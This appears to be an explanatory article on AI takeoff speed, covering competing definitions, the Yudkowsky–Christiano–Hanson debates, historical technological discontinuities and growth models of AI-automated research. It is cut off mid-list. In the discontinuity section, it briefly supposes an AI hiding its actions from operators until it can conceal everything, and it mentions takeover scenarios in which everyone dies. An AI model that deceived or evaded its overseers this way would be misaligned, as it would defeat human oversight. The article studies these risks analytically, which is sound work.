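# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and the pull towards concentrated or diffuse AI development

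## What an AI takeoff is and what fast and slow mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, along with the resulting changes in the world. Researchers disagree about how long a takeoff would last, whether it would include sudden jumps, and who would control the strongest systems at the end. They also define "fast" and "slow" differently, so the same forecast can be a fast takeoff under one published definition and a slow one under another.

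### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine far better than any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted the passage at length in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* and revived interest in it among futurists. Good wanted the machine built, and his abstract opens by saying that human survival depends on building it early. He also thought it more likely than not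 that someone would build it before 2000.

Good's argument depends on the design process repeating, a step he left implicit and Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One system must build a second, the second must build a third, and each must be better at AI research than the one before. Good's premises give a reason to expect this feedback loop, but they don't determine how much better each system is or how long each round takes. If the first round adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain will never exceed two units, even if the rounds continue forever. If every round needs a new generation of chip factories, the explosion could still happen, but it would take decades.

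Good's account also starts the loop later than it needs to, with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything. A system can help with AI research long before that. Ord lists cases that have already happened: AI has found better procedures for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. He uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people doing nearly all the research to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. If AI takes over the research gradually, no obvious moment marks the start of a takeoff, which is one reason the definitions below use different starting points.

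### What goes into better AI

Developers make a modern AI system by training it. They start with a program that contains a vast number of adjustable values, run it on examples or practice tasks, and use an automatic procedure to change the values slightly so that the results improve. How much the results improve depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the developers can run, how good their methods are, and what data or practice tasks they have.

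The number of operations is the computing power, or compute, that goes into training. It grows when developers spend more money on chips and when each dollar buys a better chip. Algorithmic progress means improvement in the methods, so that the same number of operations yields a more capable system. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, combines the two into one quantity, effective compute:

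effective compute = quality of software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute rises sixfold if the software becomes twice as good, a dollar buys one and a half times as many operations, and spending doubles. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The formula leaves out data, and it treats every new idea as a way to get the same results with less compute. Someone who expects a wholly new kind of AI will not accept this treatment of new ideas.

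Until recently, people did all the work behind each of these factors. They found better methods, designed the chips and persuaded investors. Automating AI research means handing some of that work to the systems it produces, so that a better system speeds up the search for the next one. A developer can copy a trained system at almost no cost, but each running copy occupies chips, so computing power also limits how many AI systems can do research at once.

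### Clock time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, sets out his three classes in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The endpoint is far above human level. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a machine would become as capable as all of human civilisation before it reached what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence. Bostrom was interested in which responses would be feasible at each speed, since a legislature could act during a takeoff that lasted ten years but not during one that lasted an afternoon.

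Even people with similar concerns classify takeoff speeds differently. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades. Bostrom would call both a six-month and a three-year takeoff moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow. They also allowed a different endpoint, the point at which AI does almost all economically productive work, which could come well before or well after the arrival of anything Bostrom would call superintelligent.

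### World output

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that doesn't require judging what counts as human-level. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. At 3% annual growth, output takes more than 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of about 19%, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, therefore includes several years of faster growth than any large economy has sustained.

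The same ratio applies at other scales, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. AI Impacts looked for precedents for a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, using estimates of world output that reach far back into prehistory. It searched for any time when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. It very probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though the records for that period are thin. The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify because, although growth sped up enormously, it did so through a series of doublings, none more than four times as fast as the fastest before it.

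The weakness of the test is that AI could become very capable without much effect on the economy, which is what the test measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that a takeoff would be abrupt, made this point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a running commentary on Christiano's essay followed by a conversation between the two. He argued that regulation and slow adoption hold back most of what a new technology could do. Even flawless translation software, for example, would leave the legal barriers to trade and migration in place. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission to act, at which point everyone would die. Christiano's test would classify that takeoff as fast if there were still output to measure, but nobody could have predicted it from the growth figures.

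### Tasks that AI could take over

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy considers growth rates as a measure, for instance the years from 5% annual growth to 30%, and sets them aside for much the same reason. It uses instead the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The terms are exact:

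- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so it includes the thinking in a plumber's work as well as everything in an accountant's.
- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" means that enough chips exist to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does the task. One brilliant system that costs a fortune to run does not count.

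Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A 5% threshold might be crossed through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to pay for labour, so 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion of labour a year. Nobody has a good way to observe what share of tasks AI could take over, and the list of tasks changes as the economy does.

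The period Davidson measures ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought the important disagreement was about the transition from AI that is below human level but already hugely consequential to AI that matches people at everything. His median forecast of three years covers only that transition, so it does not estimate the length of Bostrom's takeoff, although readers can easily mistake it for such an estimate.

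### Continuity with the past

The last measure compares progress with its earlier trend rather than measuring how long it takes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Chess programs, for example, made a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and one of 100 years or more as a large one.

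This measure depends on how the old trend is extended, which AI Impacts acknowledges is a matter of judgement. A feedback loop of the kind Good described is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little quicker than the last. But AI Impacts adds that if the steps sped up enough, people living through them would hardly notice the difference between the loop and a discontinuity. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that the debate had recently moved from the words "fast" and "slow" to "continuous" and "discontinuous", and that continuous progress can still be very fast.

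### Four questions that run together

Behind these measures lie four questions, and an answer to one settles surprisingly little about the others.

*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after that. Someone can expect no transformative AI before 2060 and still expect the takeoff to be over within a month once it starts.

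*How long does it last?* Bostrom and Davidson both measure this, over different stretches of the road.

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. If AI capability doubled every month, as it had for years, the takeoff would be over very quickly but would contain no sudden jump from the existing trend. The reverse is also possible, since a single breakthrough could deliver twenty years of progress in a week and the next advance could then take thirty years.

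Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length from 2008 about whether takeoff would happen in one place or in many. Yudkowsky expected one system to improve until the rest of the world could not contain it. Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects that traded and copied from one another, so that none left the others behind. He believed in a fast takeoff that happened everywhere at once, though people often class his view as slow takeoff. He thought that machine intelligence could bring the doubling time of the economy down to months.

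The answers to the four questions tend to go together. For instance, a large jump gives whoever makes it a better chance of a commanding lead. But that is a claim about cause and effect, which needs an argument, and using the same pair of words for all four questions makes it look true by definition.

### One invented path

Suppose that world output, excluding AI, is 100 units and grows 3% a year, while the output of AI systems starts tiny and grows fivefold every year, as it has for several years. Suppose also that AI systems can do much more than they are used for, because companies are slow to reorganise.

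| Year | Cognitive tasks AI could readily automate | AI output | Other output | World output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.06 | 100 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 20% | 0.3 | 103 | 103.3 | 3% |
| 2 | 35% | 1.6 | 106.1 | 107.7 | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 8 | 109.3 | 117.3 | 9% |
| 4 | 80% | 40 | 112.6 | 152.6 | 30% |
| 5 | 100% | 200 | 115.9 | 315.9 | 107% |

In year 7, AI far exceeds the best people at almost everything.

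Human-level AI arrives in year 5 and superintelligence in year 7. Bostrom would call this two-year gap a moderate takeoff, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it slow. On Davidson's measure, the takeoff lasts four years, from year 1 to year 5.

The same path is fast by Christiano's test. World output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5, after rising by only about half over the previous four years. An economist watching total output would see nothing unusual until year 3. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the general point that a path can be slow in technology and fast in output if AI's share of the economy is small until shortly before AI becomes transformative.

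Whether growth looks continuous depends on which trend one extends. AI output grew fivefold in year 5, as it had every year before, so there was no jump in that trend. World output, however, grew as much that year as it would have in about 25 years at the old 3% rate, so anyone who extended that rate and treated the year as a single step would report a moderate discontinuity.

Under the output test, a takeoff can also count as slow even if AI output triples every year. A comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example with this growth rate, assuming that AI is a perfect substitute for human work. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as large. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to match human output, so world output had roughly doubled. Ordinary growth in human output takes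 it past a full doubling, which makes the takeoff slow. Under these assumptions, the line between slow and fast is AI growth of a little over threefold a year.

The figures in the table don't depend on the answers to the other two questions. They would be the same whether year 0 was 2027 or 2077, and whether one company owned all of the AI output in year 5 or two hundred companies shared it.

### The trouble with "slow"

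Christiano summed up the slow view by saying that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. He was comparing worlds that reach superintelligence at the same time. Suppose two worlds both reach it in 2040. In the first, AI is of little use until 2039 and then improves suddenly. In the second, it can do a fifth of all cognitive work by 2034 and half by 2037. Christiano would call the second world slow, even though it has powerful AI five years before the first. If the early systems also speed up AI research, they may bring superintelligence forward to 2038, and the slow world would then be ahead throughout.

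Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. He objected that the date of superintelligence can't be treated as fixed, because it depends on the same beliefs about how intelligence scales that divide the two camps. People who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected AI's large effects to be further in the future. On Yudkowsky's version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later. Both descriptions are coherent. Christiano compared worlds with the same date for superintelligence, while Yudkowsky compared the forecasts people actually held. Which picture is right depends on how much early AI helps to build later AI.

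The terms can also mislead readers who never meet the technical sense. A minister who hears that experts expect a slow takeoff will reasonably conclude that there is plenty of time, but the experts may expect a few years of upheaval that begin soon. Several replacements are in use, including smooth and sharp, soft and hard, and gradual and abrupt. None has become standard, and "smooth" and "gradual" also suggest a process that people could keep up with. The least misleading approach is to use fast and slow only for calendar time, to use continuous and discontinuous for progress measured against its trend, and to state which events mark the start and end of the takeoff.

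### The second dispute

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would be more likely to leave power spread among many actors, because competitors would have time to catch up and developers would probably license their systems widely. Their view is one position in a second dispute, over whether AI development tends towards control by one actor or a few acting together, or towards competition among many, none of whom can dictate to the rest. Many people assume that takeoff speed determines the outcome, with a fast takeoff producing a single winner and a slow one producing many competitors.

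## Whether progress will jump

A single winner is easiest to imagine if AI progress makes a sudden jump. Whether to expect one was a central question in the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, which began on the blog Overcoming Bias and resumed in person in June 2011. A 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects the exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself to far beyond human level almost at once. Christiano later argued for gradual progress, as Hanson had, and debated Yudkowsky online in the autumn of 2021.

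Yudkowsky's case for a jump has three premises. A small change to an ape's brain produced an enormous change in what apes could do. AI may be missing one ingredient that would make everything else work. A system may be able to keep improving itself past some threshold. Any one of these could produce a jump alone, so a gradualist has to answer all three.

### From chimpanzees to humans

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and the two species still share most of their DNA. Alexander (2022) points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The second increase led to language, mathematics and spacecraft, whereas the first produced a somewhat cleverer animal.

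Yudkowsky argues that some modest change to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up a vast range of abilities at once. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet the brains it shaped for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other humans turned out to be able to design nuclear power plants. He thinks AI developers might come across a similar change. Alexander tried to estimate how long such a jump would take in AI. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged correspond to about one year. He admits that the comparison is very forced.

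Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, and that skill at science or at passing on culture contributed little to that. When an ability isn't being selected for, an easy change that would hugely improve it can go unmade for a very long time. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find the easy changes early and then improve in smaller steps. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years but neglects to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar when it opened one, but few companies that care about profit would leave that opportunity unused.

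Yudkowsky agrees that the path should look different when developers aim at general ability, and he thought the language models of 2021 were already broader, though shallower, than an animal at a comparable stage. But he objects that Christiano has only found a reason to discount the evidence for a jump, and then assumes smooth progress by default. Knowing that engineering differs from evolution isn't enough to predict how progress in engineering will go.

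In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's answer and moved slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He proposed a thought experiment as a cleaner version of the question of whether simple changes would make chimps better at accumulating culture. If someone bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress towards building a technological civilisation, would their progress be much smoother than ours was? Ngo thought Christiano would say yes, but he leaned slightly towards no himself.

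*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains the human case differently. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and only genetic changes carry over. Humans found a way to pass on what they learned, so knowledge could accumulate for the first time. If that caused the jump, AI developers shouldn't expect to repeat it, because they can already save a trained system, copy it and build on it.

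Human evolution shows that a small change in design can produce a large leap in ability. But it is one case, and evolution differs from AI research in the very respect under dispute. Alexander came to think it deserves little weight as evidence about AI, which seems right.

### A missing ingredient

Even if evolution is a poor guide, a single new idea could still make AI progress jump. In a 2021 illustration, Yudkowsky supposed that a chimpanzee already has perception, concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, and that adding some capacity for reflection produces a human. An AI project that found the equivalent addition could, unlike an ape, make the working mind a hundred times larger by buying a hundred times as many chips.

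Hanson doubted that any single ingredient could matter so much. He thought useful ability was made up of many separate pieces, such as methods, tools and facts about particular trades, which many people discover in many places. In Alexander's summary, gears lead to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single moment at which industrialisation happens. A group that found one valuable piece would still lack most of the others, and its discovery would soon spread.

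In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky declared this view refuted. His evidence included GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020 that could do a wide range of tasks nobody had separately built it for. GPT-3 counts against the idea that abilities have to come in separate pieces, but much less against the idea that they spread, since several companies later built language models of similar ability.

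Christiano's objection is more general. For most valuable things, it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version than to make the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will make the worse version first. He gives the example of a project that can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that would transform the world without being able to take it over, and six months of enormous profits would have made that worth doing.

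Yudkowsky thinks this confuses a technology with its effects. A forerunner with 95% of the ideas may have less than 10% of the impact. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and did a tenth of its business. The Wright brothers' earlier machines weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

Christiano replied that leaps like these happen in areas where few people are working. Yudkowsky's favourite example from AI was AlphaGo, the program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Christiano noted that a single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, one of the leading Go programs before it, so a large laboratory could leap ahead just by working on the problem. He expected spending on AI research to reach trillions of dollars before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, and thought that so many researchers would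 already have found the easy improvements. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's position if a field that had spent $100 billion in its whole history spent $1 trillion in a single year.

But Yudkowsky argued that even if a trillion dollars went into AI, almost none of it might go into the design that mattered. One team could then spend a billion dollars on that design before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Similarly, much of the world was spending money on ways to travel when the Wright brothers flew. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for important things that people could know but mostly don't.

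This part of the dispute depends on whether the decisive advance will come from methods that are already widely funded or from outside them. Christiano's argument against a jump is strong if the advance comes from widely funded methods, but much weaker otherwise. The total amount of investment doesn't show which is more likely.

### A threshold for self-improvement

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate a threshold. Enrico Fermi's team finished building the reactor at the University of Chicago in December 1942, by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

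Fermi calculated that the pile's chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. With k at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes he ran it, increasing about sixteen-thousandfold. With k at 0.9994, it would have levelled off. Yudkowsky suggests that AI could behave similarly. Each improvement an AI makes to itself might lead to slightly less than one further improvement on average, and then, after a change that looks unimportant, to slightly more.

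Fermi's team had plenty of warning, though. Below the threshold, one neutron starts a chain of 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, which is ten when k is 0.9, a hundred when it is 0.99 and a thousand when it is 0.999. As the physicists withdrew the control rod, they watched the reading climb and level off several times before it climbed without stopping. If AI research works like this, systems that can't quite sustain their own improvement will already multiply the work of human researchers many times over. That fits Christiano's answer that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

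Yudkowsky accepts the order but disputes the interval, since "before" could mean five days before. He says that over the last 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution, humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being just about able to build AI.

Christiano replied that AI should overtake human researchers when it works about as fast as they do, at which point doubling its ability would still take something like a year. He saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds. And if a system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, there should have been one years earlier that could do so in a month, and that slower explosion would have happened first. He thought an abrupt takeoff was very likely, however, if people refused to use AI in AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day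 became willing or able.

So a threshold can exist without causing a surprise. It would cause one only if developers passed very quickly through the stage just below it, or didn't use the systems they had at that stage.

### How often technologies jump

Both men relied on favourite examples, whereas AI Impacts tried to count cases. Its researchers collected 21 case studies of technologies whose progress might have jumped, and found historical data for 38 related trends. They then checked each new data point for a jump, which they measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the departure from it to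 be meaningful.

Ten events produced a robust jump of at least a hundred years.

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
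| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

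Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one such jump. That is too high as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes the sample as heavily skewed towards large jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. He guessed that about a third of these, or 4 in 50, would pass the stricter test.

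The base rate also depends on the question. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but that about 14% of all the progress came from such jumps. A takeoff packs much progress into a few years, so the annual rate would understate the danger. The better starting point for the chance that the step to human-level AI will fall inside a jump is 14%, reduced somewhat to account for how the researchers chose the trends.

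Most of the jumps came in features that weren't the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. This pattern favours Christiano, who expects smooth progress where people care about the result. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, and they most resemble the case Yudkowsky has in mind because they combined new physics, enormous investment and a critical mass.

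Several records jumped when a steadily improving technology passed a threshold in some other quantity, such as range. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they couldn't hold the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to cross it. By then they were far faster than ships, so the record jumped. Grace notes that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 in the same way.

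AI Impacts treats the first appearance of a technology separately from a jump in an existing trend, because anything that starts at zero has to leave zero at some point. The first powered flight and the first chain reaction are first appearances, so the base rate doesn't really cover Yudkowsky's best examples. Jumps also often marked the start of a faster period. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warns that this was a quick observation, but if it holds, an unexpected leap in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

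### The record in AI

AI Impacts included two measures of AI in its study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in the ImageNet image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012. It found no discontinuity of ten years in either. The ImageNet data include AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people remember as a revolution. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the trend was very short.

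Yudkowsky's evidence comes from single tasks. Besides AlphaGo, he cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did far better than specialists had expected. In a later conversation with Christiano, he offered EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, as a direct refutation of Christiano's view. He said he was having trouble finding out how many frames the earlier program MuZero would have needed, and the size of the jump can't be measured without that number. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky still seemed to be overestimating AlphaGo, and asked whether he had a sense of how the quality of chess programs had changed over time.

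The two came closest to making predictions that could be tested against each other when they discussed Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for writing computer code. Christiano thought it wasn't yet useful and expected a series of slightly less bad coding assistants, whose value would grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two. By late 2026, AI systems often finished programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had reached that point through a long run of releases. This fits Christiano's description better, but it is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had ruled almost nothing out. Christiano had complained that someone who rules nothing out shouldn't claim later that events proved him right.

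Broad capability indices, which combine scores from many benchmarks into one number, have also risen without anything close to a ten-year jump up to late 2026, though their pace has varied. They are weaker evidence than they look, because averaging over many tasks smooths out a leap on any one of them, and because the indices are so new that a ten-year jump would exceed all the progress they have recorded.

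A deeper problem with relying on an index is that steady progress on it can also have very uneven effects on society. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, and a researcher who found the right measure afterwards would draw a smooth curve through them.

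In a more sinister example from Yudkowsky, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. But an AI certain of hiding everything could act. A test of how well the AI conceals things might show a small improvement between versions while its behaviour changed completely. A smooth index therefore can't rule out a sudden change unless someone also shows that the effects rise in step with the score, though none of this makes a sudden change likely.

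### Smooth and fast

Christiano thinks smooth progress is more likely, but Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Even the smooth path he expects would be fast. In the 2021 exchange he described AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubles it again after perhaps another six months, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that powerful AI would come through many small, well-funded innovations with no secrets along the way, and thought that everyone would still die at the end.

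They disagree about how much warning there would be and whether earlier systems would resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to learn from, but they agree that continuous progress can be very fast. If each doubling in Christiano's example took half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would happen within a single year, with no break in the trend.

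## How AI research by AI could accelerate itself

In Christiano's example, AI doubled the speed of AI research, and each further doubling took less time than the one before. The doublings can get shorter only if AI adds to research faster than research gets harder. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones usually take more work.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to compare the growth of the AI workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. An AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two systems. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (six, then eighteen), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress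 keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many (three, then four and a half), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an endless series of doublings would be over in eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the workforce doubles each time while the work needed grows by only half.

### The growth equation

The usual mathematical model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

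progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Progress is how much A rises in a given time.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them do the same work or get in each other's way, so λ is usually lower. With λ at 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about a third.

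The other exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29%, so growth keeps slowing. Jones argued that modern economies grew steadily because the number of researchers kept rising.

To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. If AI does all the research, the workforce is computing power multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

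progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Now suppose that computing power stays fixed. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Researchers usually combine the two into a single number, the returns to research, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Researchers can estimate r without measuring λ and β separately. For software to improve at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as L. So r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. They can instead compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, even though people have done nearly all of that research so far.

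### Working through the doublings

In this model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | Months it takes if λ = 1 and β = 0.5 (r = 2) | Months it takes if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 7.4 |
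| 10th | 0.3 | 11.2 |
| First ten together | 20 | 84 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take less than two years in the first case and seven years in the second, where each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. In the first case, all the doublings after the tenth add little time, and the whole infinite series takes about 20 months.

Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last instead of 71%, and the whole series of doublings takes about 46 months.

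A loop that fizzles out can still produce a lot of progress first. In an example from Eth and Davidson, software is already doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year, which they think may be comparable to recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined. If r were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

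The world's population once doubled faster and faster, because more people could farm more land and also thought of better ways to farm it. According to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the population was 200 million in the year 0 and took about 1,100 years to double. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect any such acceleration to end eventually, because r falls as a system approaches its physical limits.

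The step from L to C × A is the most questionable part of the model, because it treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones. This implies, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that is hard to believe. Ord makes the related point that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.

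### What r has been so far

The best data come from image recognition. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. The research group Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

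These figures leave out improvements that let AI do new things, which Eth and Davidson consider more important than efficiency. But researchers also had more computing power every year, and some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments it allowed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if a field's progress partly came from software advances made elsewhere. Eth and Davidson settled on a range of about 0.5 to 2 if computing power stops growing. They thought an explosion was "at least decently likely" in that case if people did nothing to prevent it, but they also thought nobody could be confident either way.

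Davidson later worked out a central estimate with Thomas Houlden. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, began with the 1.4 from image recognition and adjusted it five times:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method also lets developers train a more capable system.
- They raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting.
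- They lowered it to 3, because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because some past discoveries were easy gains that appeared only when larger computers became available.
- They lowered it to 1.2, because the returns will probably get worse before AI takes over the research.

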